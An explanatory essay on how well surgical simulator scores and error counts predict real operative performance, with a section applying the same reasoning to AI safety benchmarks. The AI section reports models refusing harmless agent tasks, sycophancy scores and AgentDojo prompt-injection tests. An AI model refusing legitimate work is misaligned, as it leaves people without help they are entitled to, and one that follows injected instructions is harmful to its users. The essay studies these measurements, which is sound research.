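Every surgeon outscores every resident. If the scores had nothing to do with experience, the surgeons would get the five highest scores only once in 252 times, so the result easily passes the usual statistical test. The score is also almost perfectly repeatable, because everyone will have the same rank next week.

Across all ten people, higher scores go with fewer patient complications (rank correlation −0.76), but within each group the correlation is exactly zero. The score separates surgeons from residents but is useless for choosing among surgeons or deciding which resident needs more practice. A study that correlates scores with outcomes can therefore have the same problem as a known-groups comparison if it mixes people of very different experience.

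Pass marks have the same problem. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* set the pass mark for a simulator of broken-wrist surgery where the score distributions of novices and experienced surgeons crossed. Every novice scored below the mark and every experienced surgeon above it. The same method would put a pass mark for the age score somewhere between 28 and 42, and it would separate the two groups just as perfectly. The wrist simulator has better support than the age score because a worldwide panel of experts agreed on what it should measure, but the clean separation adds little to that support.

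Comparing people of similar experience avoids much of the confounding. But because these people differ less from one another, range restriction weakens the correlations, and researchers need more participants to detect a real effect.

### General capability as the confounder

AI models differ in general capability rather than years of practice, and a stronger model tends to do better on any test that requires reading, knowledge or reasoning. A safety score that rises with general capability may therefore measure only that capability.

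Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this was. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. They correlated this capability score with scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where needed so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
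|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

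Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They call it "safetywashing" to present gains in capability as progress in safety. The models are now old and few of the tests involved agents, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

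The table also shows why capability cannot simply be treated as a nuisance variable. Scores on tests of moral knowledge correlated with capability, while scores on tests of how models tend to behave did not. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that this pattern holds for other benchmarks without measuring it. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something useful. An agent has to understand a payment rule before it can follow it, so some capability is part of competence, just as experience makes surgeons better. But a higher score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that safety improved beyond what greater capability alone would bring.

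The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of task. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Take a model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, and another that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better:

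- Stronger model: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- Weaker model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

A weaker model can score worse on a calibration test simply because it knows less. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.96 when measured by the Brier score, but at 0.20 when they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their 2026 audit when they correlated several R-Judge measures with the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA for 20 models. One of these measures was specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe.

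| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall of unsafe records | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, yet it correlates with MMLU scores more strongly than either does, probably because models differ in how readily they answer "unsafe". Answering "unsafe" more often raises recall and lowers specificity, so this difference largely cancels out in the average, leaving the ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. That ability seems to depend on general capability. Specificity's low correlation with MMLU does not make it a better safety measure, because a model that called every record safe would have perfect specificity.

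These correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. On the first nine models, specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85, which would have supported the opposite conclusion. The correlation for balanced accuracy is steadier, staying between 0.66 and 0.82 when Wang and colleagues left out each developer's models in turn.

### Weak agents that look safe

Capability can also distort a score in the other direction, because AgentHarm counts failed harmful attempts as safe. Here are two invented agents:

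| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful tasks it attempts | 80% | 20% |
| Average share of criteria it meets when it tries | 10% | 90% |
| Harm score | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Safety score (1 − harm score) | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The weak agent looks safer even though it attempts four times as many harmful tasks. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) describes how weaker agents fail at such tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower than GPT-4o partly because it invented the details it passed to tools and recovered less well from the resulting errors. It also sometimes messaged one person when the task required messaging several.

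Counting success makes sense because some attacks that break a model's safeguards also leave it too confused to do much damage, so a test that recorded only refusals would overstate the danger. The harm score is a reasonable measure of how much an agent achieves when someone misuses it. It is a poorer measure of the agent's disposition, and a developer who later gives the same disposition to a stronger model may get a much more harmful agent.

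In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models compared, at 0.89. But it recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge, so its high rank is not evidence of good judgement about danger. The safety score does not distinguish inability from refusal, and either may partly explain the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.1 models often struggled to write tool calls correctly, and the largest Llama-3.1 model refused 88.3% of the harmful requests in their tests.

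But weakness does not explain the whole ranking. Mistral-Nemo had the lowest GPQA score of the 18 and a safety score of only 0.35, while o3-mini had the highest GPQA score and a safety score of 0.77. The rank correlation between GPQA and AgentHarm safety, calculated from the audit's figures, is only about +0.1. Refusals seem to matter more, since the agents' refusal rates, as graded by another AI model, correlated with their safety scores at 0.69.

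Tests of injected instructions have the same difficulty. *AgentDojo*'s strict check requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right details, so an attempted transfer to the wrong account counts as a failed attack, as *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out. In that paper's tests, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under its default instructions, but the transcripts showed that the model often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. Putting off an action for that reason is not resistance to the attacker, though it may be sensible caution. The team therefore told the agent that it had enough information to act.

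Refusals can be misleading too. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. Some models refused more of the longest harmful tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues attribute this to agents whose failure to plan the work looked like a refusal. But when they gave agents the correct tool for each step, which removed most of the planning, every model's overall refusal rate rose. Failed planning could still account for some refusals on the longest tasks, but difficult planning also seems to make agents less likely to refuse.

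The harmless tasks are a more useful check than the harmful ones. Given the correct tools, GPT-5-Mini refused 95% of harmful tasks and 35% of harmless ones, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 94% of harmful tasks and no harmless ones. When the agents had to choose their own tools, Qwen3-32B refused 16% of harmful tasks and 19% of harmless ones, so its refusals weren't evidence that it had recognised harm.

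### What adjusting for capability can repair

Researchers can adjust a correlation statistically for capability. Suppose a safety score S correlates with some outcome O, and both correlate with capability C. The correlation that remains after adjustment is

(r_SO − r_SC × r_OC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_OC²))

If S and O correlate at 0.49, and each correlates with C at 0.7, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0. Capability then accounts for the whole correlation between S and O, so the safety score adds nothing to a prediction based on capability. Wang and colleagues use a rank-based version of this method and measure capability as the average of MMLU and GPQA scores.

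The adjustment is only as good as the capability measure. Suppose the researchers' capability test correlates with true capability at 0.8 instead of perfectly. In the same example, the correlations with the test fall to 0.56, and the adjusted result becomes (0.49 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.26. The safety score now seems to help predict the outcome beyond capability, although capability is all that connects the two. This is a realistic concern, because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and not planning or tool use, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

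If agents need reading comprehension to notice danger, adjusting for capability also removes part of the competence the test is meant to measure. The adjustment cannot restore missing information either. Among the audited models, the share of valid InjecAgent outputs rose with capability (ρ = +0.55), so leaving out invalid outputs discards more of the weak models' results. And because an adjusted correlation describes a set of models, it cannot show whether Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 by refusing or by failing.

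Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep adjusting for capability, so they recommend building the adjustment into the benchmark itself. In earlier work on image recognition, researchers proposed robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later studies gradually stopped using them.

AgentHarm allows one such control because every harmful task has a harmless counterpart. For example, one harmful task asks the agent to order a fake passport, and its counterpart asks the agent to report a lost passport to a consulate. If an agent is equally able at both kinds of task, dividing its harm score by its score on the harmless tasks estimates how often it attempts harmful ones. For the invented agents, this gives their true rates, 0.08 / 0.10 = 80% and 0.18 / 0.90 = 20%. The estimates are also close to the share of harmful requests that two real models did not refuse. Andriushchenko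 and colleagues' figures give an estimate of 54% for GPT-4o, compared with an actual share of 51%, and 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 15%.

Another control is to make the forbidden action so easy that inability can't plausibly explain why an agent didn't take it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adapts WASP, a test of injected instructions on websites, because an agent may resist an attack only when following it is too much work. The new version includes an attack that succeeds if the agent clicks a single highlighted link, which any agent able to use the website can do. Even these controls give no useful estimate for an agent that fails at nearly all harmless tasks, so the tester should report that the benchmark did not test the agent's restraint.

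## Simulator scores and performance in the operating room

A known-groups comparison uses only simulator scores. To test whether those scores predict performance in the operating room, researchers also have to rate the same surgeons while they operate and check whether the two sets of scores correlate. Some studies find correlations above 0.8 and others find none, and much of this variation comes from small samples and differences in who took part.

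### Damage on the simulator and errors in surgery

The best evidence for error counts comes from a study of ten surgical residents who had each removed between one and 16 gallbladders by keyhole surgery. Each resident did seven exercises three times on the LapSim simulator and removed one gallbladder from a patient. Two experts watched videos of the operations without knowing who was operating, and rated time, errors and economy of movement on a modified form of OSATS, a widely used rating scale for surgical skill.

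Residents who damaged more tissue on the simulator tended to get worse error ratings in the operation. Six of the 11 error measures correlated significantly with the rating, at 0.67 to 0.89. Time on the simulator was a weaker predictor, correlating with time in surgery on only one of the seven exercises, clipping (0.74). Economy of movement was the best predictor, with significant correlations on 12 of 14 measures, reaching up to 0.98.

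These figures are less precise than they look. The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which chance errors are roughly bell-shaped:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.74, z is 0.95. The standard error on this scale is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.378 for ten people, so the 95% interval runs from 0.95 − 1.96 × 0.378 = 0.21 to 0.95 + 1.96 × 0.378 = 1.69. Converted back to correlations, the interval is about 0.21 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong. For the lowest of the six error correlations, 0.67, the interval is 0.07 to 0.91.

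The researchers also tested about 32 correlations, counting each exercise and measure once. With a 5% cut-off, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average, and they found 19. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though all 32 tests share the same ten operations, so one unusually difficult gallbladder could affect many of them. The size of the correlations is more doubtful. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so any significant result was bound to look strong, and a correlation of 0.6 between simulator time and operating time would not have been significant.

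The p-values published for two of the error results also look too high. With ten people, correlations of 0.80 and 0.81 should have p-values below 0.01, but the published values are 0.05 and 0.04, which would fit six or seven people. Some data may be missing, or the figures may be misprinted. The study is still encouraging for error counts, because its participants were all fairly inexperienced and errors predicted performance in the operating room more consistently than times did.

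### FLS scores and ratings of real operations

The evidence for FLS starts with a larger group of 40 surgeons, 22 of them in their first two years of training and eight in their fifth year or beyond. Each took the FLS skills test and had an operation rated within the same six months. An observer rated the operation on the GOALS scale, giving one to five points each for depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy. FLS scores correlated with the ratings at 0.77, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.87, and still predicted them after the researchers adjusted for experience.

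The best cut-off was an FLS score of 70, which correctly identified 91% of those who operated at the level of the experienced surgeons and 86% of those who did not. Because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 40 people, it would probably be somewhat less accurate for other people.

*Do Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) and LapVR Evaluation Metrics Predict Intra-Operative* (Steigerwald, 2013) compared the two simulators on 26 residents at the University of Manitoba. Each resident did four FLS tasks and five LapVR tasks, and removed a patient's gallbladder while a senior surgeon supervised and rated the operation. The thesis reports its results as R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other explains. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation.

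| | 16 junior residents | 10 senior residents | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average FLS score | 190 | 286 | 227 |
| Average GOALS rating | 11.5 | 20.7 | 15.0 |
| R² between the two | 0.004 | 0.307 | 0.388 |
| Size of the correlation | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

FLS scores correlated with ratings at 0.62 across all 26 residents, but they did not predict ratings among the juniors, and the result among the seniors was not significant (p = 0.10). Seniors scored far higher than juniors on both measures. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the thesis, that gap would have produced a correlation of about 0.57 even if FLS scores and ratings had been unrelated within each group. The invented age score in the previous section had the same property. Most of the 0.62 therefore reflects the difference between seniors and juniors, as in a known-groups comparison.

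The juniors' result has other possible causes. On average, the juniors operated 149 days after their simulator session, compared with three days for the seniors. The juniors also led about two keyhole procedures in between, so their skill may have changed. The rater was in the room and would normally know how senior a resident was, which could have widened the gap between the groups.

The LapVR did less well. Only clipping and knot tying predicted GOALS ratings across all residents, and the clipping measure was just the time taken, so that result is not evidence about errors. Steigerwald also describes an error penalty that may have been too heavy. Anyone who strayed more than 2 mm from the line when cutting the gauze circle lost a flat 75 points, compared with 20 for a failed knot, which may be too few. Gauze cutting was the only FLS task on which the seniors did not reliably outscore the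 juniors, and Steigerwald suspects the penalty was the reason.

Steigerwald and colleagues later reported on 14 first-year residents who had led an average of 0.8 keyhole operations. The residents removed gallbladders from live pigs, so nobody had to take over to protect a patient. The surgeon who rated them did not know their simulator scores. FLS scores did not correlate with the ratings (R² = 0.000, p = 0.98), and none of the five LapVR tasks significantly predicted the ratings.

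Three of the LapVR tasks nevertheless had R² values between 0.43 and 0.49. Fitting several measures to a few people produces a high R² even if the measures are random numbers. The average is k/(n − 1) for k measures and n people. Peg transfer used four measures, so chance would give an R² of about 4/13 = 0.31, and the observed 0.48 is close enough to that to be only weak evidence of a real relationship.

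Steigerwald and colleagues think the simulators failed because complete beginners differ too little in ability, but their own figures give this limited support. The standard deviation of the beginners' FLS scores was 61, slightly more than the 57 among the juniors in the thesis. Their operative ratings also varied more than those of all 26 residents in the thesis (6.7 against 5.2). The ratings are also puzzling because the beginners averaged 21.5 out of 25 on pigs, while the senior residents averaged only 20.7 on patients.

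The small sample is the simpler explanation. A correlation of zero among 14 people has a 95% interval from −0.53 to 0.53, so FLS may have been useless or moderately useful for this group. The two Manitoba studies also drew on the same training programmes and may share some residents, in which case they aren't two independent failures.

### The same conflict in robotic surgery

Studies of robotic surgery disagree in a similar way, even when they use the same simulator and the same kind of rating. *Performance of robotic simulated skills tasks is positively associated with clinical robotic* (Aghazadeh, Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested 17 trainees and four experts on the simulator for the da Vinci surgical robot. The median trainee had never been the main surgeon in a robotic operation, while the median expert had been in 117. Simulator scores correlated at 0.81 with ratings on GEARS, a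 scale for robotic skill, during part of a prostate removal.

At the University of Virginia, ten fully trained robotic surgeons also did da Vinci simulator tasks, and three experts rated clips of their operations on GEARS. The correlation between simulator scores and GEARS ratings was −0.03. All ten surgeons had a robotic practice and had done between 20 and 346 cases each in the previous four years. The interval is again wide (−0.65 to 0.61) because only ten people took part, but the obvious reason for the contrast is the difference in who took part.

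In a study at the University of Southern California, 20 surgeons stitched on a simulator, and graders scored them on the same technique scale that they used for videos of the surgeons joining the bladder to the urethra in live surgery. The correlation between the two scores was 0.56 overall, 0.83 among the six trainees, and a non-significant 0.37 among the 14 experts. The experts' median score in live surgery was 14 out of 15, which left little variation to predict.

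The hysterectomy evidence is less favourable. *Virtual Reality Simulation Has Weak Correlation with Overall Trainee Robot-Assisted Laparoscopic Hysterectomy* (2022) covers 29 operations by 21 trainees, who did simulator exercises on the day they operated. Higher total simulator scores correlated with lower ratings for the use of both hands (ρ = −0.46) and for control of force (ρ = −0.39). Scores on one exercise, stitching tubes together, correlated positively with force control while the trainee closed the top of the vagina (ρ = 0.73).

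Seniority may again explain why the simulator seems to select the worse surgeons. The more advanced trainees scored lower on the simulator than the less advanced ones (medians of 78.8 and 86.6). *Determining the metrics of competence in robotic hysterectomy* (Arcamo, Murugappan and colleagues, 2025), a review of six studies, reports that they also got higher ratings for using both hands in the operation. This pattern would create a negative correlation between the two scores, whereas in Manitoba seniority raised both and created a positive one.

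Arcamo and colleagues add that, before the day of surgery, the trainees had practised the exercises until they passed. This removed most of the low scores. The outcome measure was also weak, because overall GEARS ratings did not separate the more advanced trainees from the less advanced, and a simulator cannot predict differences in skill that the rating misses.

### How a narrow range hides a real relationship

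The effect of range restriction is easy to calculate. Suppose operative ratings depend partly on the skill that a simulator measures and partly on other things, such as the patient's anatomy and the rater's mood. Suppose also that simulator scores and operative ratings have a correlation of 0.6 in a mixed group. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the part of the rating that simulator scores predict has a variance of 0.6² = 0.36, and the rest has a variance of 0.64.

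Now take a group whose simulator scores have only half the spread. The standard deviation of the predictable part falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so its variance is 0.09. The rest stays at 0.64, because anatomy and raters vary as much as before. The new correlation is

0.3 / √(0.09 + 0.64) = 0.35

The simulator still measures the same skill just as well, but R² has fallen from 0.36 to 0.12. Researchers would need about 20 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, and about 62 for a correlation of 0.35. Most studies of similar surgeons have had far fewer than 62 participants.

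| Who took part | Score | Correlation with operative rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 surgeons, first-year residents to specialists | FLS | 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.87 |
| 26 residents, years one to five | FLS | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.81 |
| The 16 juniors among them | FLS | About 0 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| The 10 seniors among them | FLS | 0.55 | −0.12 to 0.88 |
| 14 first-year residents, on pigs | FLS | 0.00 | −0.53 to 0.53 |
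| 17 trainees and 4 experts | da Vinci simulator | 0.81 | 0.57 to 0.92 |
| 10 fully trained robotic surgeons | da Vinci simulator | −0.03 | −0.65 to 0.61 |

The intervals are approximate and are calculated from the sample sizes by the method shown earlier. The correlation is clearly positive in every mixed group, but the interval includes zero in every narrow group. Most of the narrow groups' intervals also include 0.5, so these studies leave open whether simulator scores correlate with performance in the operating room among people with similar experience.

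Range restriction does not fully explain the weak correlation among the Manitoba juniors, however. Their FLS scores had 77% of the spread of the whole group's, which should have reduced the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.52, but it was close to zero. Chance could account for the rest of the drop in a sample of 16, and so could the long delay before surgery or a test that mostly measures seniority. By contrast, the ten LapSim residents had high correlations despite their similar experience. Economy of movement was an especially good predictor in that group, but *Simulator motion analysis metrics do not add to FLS score in predicting*, a study of 17 surgeons, found that measures of instrument movement added no predictive value beyond the FLS score.

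The most serious errors are often too rare to correlate with a score. In one study, 20 residents trained on five laparoscopic tasks and then took a test on a simulator that combines physical models with computer tracking. The researchers compared the computer's movement measures with results that would matter in a patient, such as leaks and slipped knots. Path length, the distance the instruments travelled, correlated with the time taken at 0.54 to 0.71. But only 5% of knots slipped and nothing leaked, so the study could not test whether any measure predicts leaks. Tissue damage varied more, but the two raters agreed on it much less than on the other results (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against more than 0.80).

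### What happens when the studies are combined

Combining studies reduces the influence of chance. One team searched the literature up to February 2013 for studies that compared health workers' scores in a simulation with how they or their patients did in practice. It found 33 studies with 1,203 participants, mostly doctors in training.

| Outcome in practice | Studies | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
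|---|---|---|---|
| What the health worker did | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| How long it took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| What happened to patients | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.51 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the better simulator score will also do better in practice about 67% of the time. With a correlation of 0.24, the figure is about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. Correlations of this size are useful for deciding who needs more practice but too weak for judging a single person with confidence.

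The interval for patient outcomes includes zero but extends to 0.47, so these five studies don't establish whether simulation scores predict what happens to patients. A lower figure is to be expected for patient outcomes, because recovery also depends on age, illness and care from the rest of the hospital. The pooled figures cover many kinds of score, from checklists to expert ratings, so they are not estimates for error counts in particular.

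Reviews of more recent work have the same strengths and weaknesses. Medical Dialogues' *Systematic Review Reveals Virtual Proficiency Predicts Robotic Surgical Success* reports on 13 studies from 2014 to 2024, in which simulator scores and operative ratings correlated at 0.717. The 281 participants ranged from medical students to expert surgeons, and such a wide range of skill makes a correlation look stronger. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* calls the evidence that simulator scores predict surgical performance "more variable" than other evidence of validity. In one study it covers, simulator performance predicted the quality of the join between bladder and urethra. In another, LapSim scores did not correlate significantly with trainees' results when they removed kidneys from pigs.

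*Quality over quantity* (Iaroseski, Bigolin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the training records of 57 surgeons on a robotic simulator in Brazil. Average scores in the basic exercises correlated with the final stitching score at 0.28, while time spent on those exercises did not (−0.01). Iaroseski and colleagues conclude that the quality of early performance matters more than the amount of practice. They may be right, but this result is weak support, because only four of the 96 correlations in their main table are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about five. The final score also came from the simulator, so the study does not show how anyone performed in surgery.

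The most suggestive results for patients concern recovery of bladder control after prostate removal. The Southern California team had follow-up data on 117 operations by ten of its experts. Two years after surgery, 98.5% of patients whose surgeon scored high for driving the needle on the simulator had regained control, compared with 84.9% of those whose surgeon scored low. The differences at three, six and 12 months were not significant. *A Multi-institution Study on the Association of Virtual Reality Skills with Continence*, by Chu, Wong and colleagues, followed up with 46 surgeons at five centres. Among the experts, recovery at three months was associated with two simulator subskills, the angle at which the surgeon held the needle and how smoothly it moved. Both studies suggest that stitching technique on a simulator may be related to recovery, but they found the link for different parts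 of the technique and at different times after surgery. Both used graders' judgments of technique rather than the simulator's error count.

### Better surgeons through practice

Much of the evidence that people cite for simulators is about a different question, whether practising on them makes surgeons better. The strongest early study of this is a randomised trial by Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002), *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*. They assigned 16 residents at Yale to ordinary training, either alone or with added practice on the MIST VR. The second group practised until they made as few errors and used electric current as economically as four experienced surgeons, with both hands and twice in a row. This took three to eight sessions of about an hour.

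Every resident then separated a gallbladder from a patient's liver. Two surgeons watched the videos without knowing which residents had trained on the simulator, and recorded errors minute by minute. Residents with simulator training averaged 1.19 errors per operation and the others 7.38, a statistically significant difference (P < 0.01). The trained group was also 29% faster, though with 16 residents that difference was not significant. Shorter operating time explains little of the difference in errors, because at the untrained group's rate of errors per minute, an operation 29% shorter would still have had about five.

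The trial shows that practice on this simulator reduced errors in this part of the operation. It doesn't show that simulator scores predict errors, because nobody checked whether the residents with the best scores made the fewest. A drill can help everyone who does it even if its scores rank them badly. A test can also predict performance without improving it, as an eye test can predict who will struggle to read a screen although practising the letters improves nobody's sight.

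Training everyone to a fixed standard narrows the spread of simulator scores, which makes them worse at predicting performance in the operating room. In another randomised trial, surgical residents who trained on FLS improved their operating room ratings by 6.1 points, compared with 1.8 for residents who did not. After training, the trained group's simulator scores averaged 95 and varied by about 4 points, while the others averaged 60.5 and varied by about 23. If the spread shrank to a sixth, a correlation of 0.6 between simulator scores and operating room performance would fall to about 0.13. So a hospital that requires everyone to reach the standard should expect final scores to predict very little within the group, even if the training helped them a great deal.

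Reviews often mix evidence that simulator scores predict performance with evidence that simulator training improves it. *Training in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that simulation performance correlated with better performance in the operating room in 37 of 45 studies, but it describes these studies as having control groups without simulation training, which tests the benefit of training. Arcamo and colleagues count a similar comparison as evidence of predictive validity. In that study, 14 surgeons who had trained to expert standards on a simulator took 21.7 minutes over part of a hysterectomy, compared with 30.9 minutes for surgeons without such training. *Validation of a synthetic lumbar spinal endoscopy simulator* has the same ambiguity in its title. It found that supervisors had to step in a median of once with students who had practised and 4.5 times with students who had not.

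The benefits of training also shrink between the simulator and the patient, much as the pooled correlations do. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) compared training that continues until the learner reaches a set standard with other simulation training. Training to a set standard had a large effect on skills, but only small effects on behaviour in practice and on patients.

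### The case for errors defined for one operation

Seymour and colleagues' trial also supports counting errors, provided that the errors are defined precisely for the task. Four surgeons and a behavioural scientist watched recordings of gallbladder removals and discussed what could go wrong. They then chose eight events in the one phase they wanted to study, including burning the wrong tissue, injuring the gallbladder, cutting in the wrong plane and letting an instrument go out of view. They wrote criteria for deciding whether each event had occurred and left out anything an observer would have to infer, such as why a resident hesitated.

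Seymour and colleagues deliberately avoided global ratings, which require an observer to weigh everything that happened. Recording whether an instrument was out of view during a given minute requires much less judgment. They report that their two observers agreed 91% of the time. The error definitions also helped with teaching. Before operating, every resident watched a video of the errors and took a short test on recognising them, and the simulator training focused on avoiding errors rather than on speed.

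The agreement figure is less reassuring if it includes the minutes in which neither observer saw an error. If each observer marked an error in 5% of the boxes at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the boxes without having detected anything. Measures that correct for chance agreement avoid this problem, and the correction matters a great deal when errors are rare.

Counting errors precisely also does not establish which errors should be counted. Two of the eight events, failing to make progress and needing the supervisor to take over, are signs of difficulty rather than injuries. Failure to make progress accounted for about 30% of the untrained group's errors. Observation began only after the surgeons had identified and divided the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, so mistakes in that step could not be counted. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that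 they defined errors as departures from good technique, without linking them to harm, and that competence also involves recognising anatomy and making decisions.

Their approach still has an advantage over a general simulator score because, when a resident's error total is high, the record shows what went wrong and in which minute. Only patients' records can show whether such a list identifies the surgeons whose patients come to harm.

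## Errors counted in real operations and what happened to patients

In the pooled simulator studies, the correlation between scores and patient outcomes was only 0.24, and the interval included zero. Keyhole surgery allows a more direct test. The surgeon already works through a camera, so researchers can record the operation, count the errors and look up the patient's outcome.

### How OCHRA counts errors

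The main method is Observational Clinical Human Reliability Analysis (OCHRA). It derives from human reliability analysis, which engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries use to predict where people will make mistakes. *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis* (Tang and Cuschieri, 2020) describes how a group in Dundee adapted the engineering method to analyse recordings of operations.

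The researchers first divide the operation into steps. A trained observer then watches the whole unedited video and logs every error, noting the step, the instrument, what went wrong and what followed. For "what went wrong", the observer chooses from ten error modes, which Humm, Peckham-Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, list in full. Six are procedural:

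- the surgeon leaves out a step
- completes it only partly
- repeats it
- adds a second step
- does a different step instead
- does the steps in the wrong order

The other four concern execution. The surgeon uses too much force, speed or distance, uses too little, works in the wrong direction, or works on the wrong structure or layer of tissue.

An error is consequential if it does damage or forces the surgeon to spend time correcting it. It is inconsequential, or a near miss, if it does neither but could have in slightly different circumstances. For example, pulling too hard is a consequential error if it tears a small vessel and a near miss if it doesn't.

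Tang and Cuschieri found 26 studies that used OCHRA or its parent method. They report 7,869 consequential errors in 719 operations, or about 11 per operation. That figure may include some harmless errors, because the largest study they cover found about the same rate when it counted consequential and harmless errors together (2,242 in 200 gallbladder removals).

Specialists make many errors too. In *2D versus 3D laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, Curtis, Conti and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of camera in rectal cancer operations that remove the rectum and the fatty tissue around it. All nine surgeons were consultants with long experience of the procedure. The 77 usable videos contained 1,377 errors, with a median of 18 per operation and a range from 2 to 49. Half of the errors happened outside the pelvis. Some researchers review only the pelvic part of the operation, which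 would have given a median of 8 errors here.

Error totals vary even more between research teams. Three studies used OCHRA on gallbladder removals. Humm and colleagues asked surgeons to log errors in nine operations. Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, analysed 106 operations in Mexico. The randomised trial *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors* covered 99.

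| Gallbladder removals | Errors logged | Errors per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 200, in the largest study that Tang and Cuschieri cover | 2,242 | 11.2 |
| 9, each watched by eight of Humm and colleagues' surgeons | 550 | 7.6 per observer |
| 106, Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues | 705 | 6.7 |
| 99, *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors* | 92 | 0.9 |

The teams of observers must have differed in what they counted as an error, since the surgeons in the first row probably did not operate twelve times as badly as those in the last. A count is therefore meaningful only when compared with other counts from the same observers.

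Even trained observers disagree at first. In *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025) had two raters mark errors in the same 11 videos, then divided the number of matching errors by the number that either rater had marked. This measure is stricter than the one behind the 91% agreement in the Yale trial of simulator training, because stretches of video without errors do not raise the result. The median agreement was 35%. It rose to 90% after the raters met to settle their thresholds, but they were rating the same videos again, so two new raters might not do as well. In Humm and colleagues' study, two of the ten surgeons logged 357 of the 907 errors, and the team left both out of the main analysis.

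### Do patients with more errors do worse?

A study of 20 rectal cancer operations at a hospital in Yeovil, England, found a correlation of 0.61 between the number of errors and blood loss. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) cites it as evidence that such scores are related to outcomes. With 20 operations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.83. Part of the correlation is also built in, because the observer recorded bleeding as the consequence of 86 of the errors, and an operation with many such errors will involve more blood loss.

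The same study also compared error counts with a more independent measure, a pathologist's grade of how cleanly the surgeon had cut around the rectum. The quality of this cut affects the risk that the cancer will return. Operations with more errors received worse grades (correlation magnitude 0.51). Error counts did not correlate significantly with operating time, and the study was too small to test whether they predicted complications after surgery.

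*Clinical evaluation of intraoperative near misses in laparoscopic rectal cancer surgery* (2021) compared errors with patient outcomes in 175 operations from two randomised trials. Observers logged 1,113 errors, of which 698 were near misses, meaning they did no damage and needed no correction. Patients who developed early complications had a median of four near misses, compared with three for the others (P < 0.001). Patients with more complications, or more serious ones, also had more near misses.

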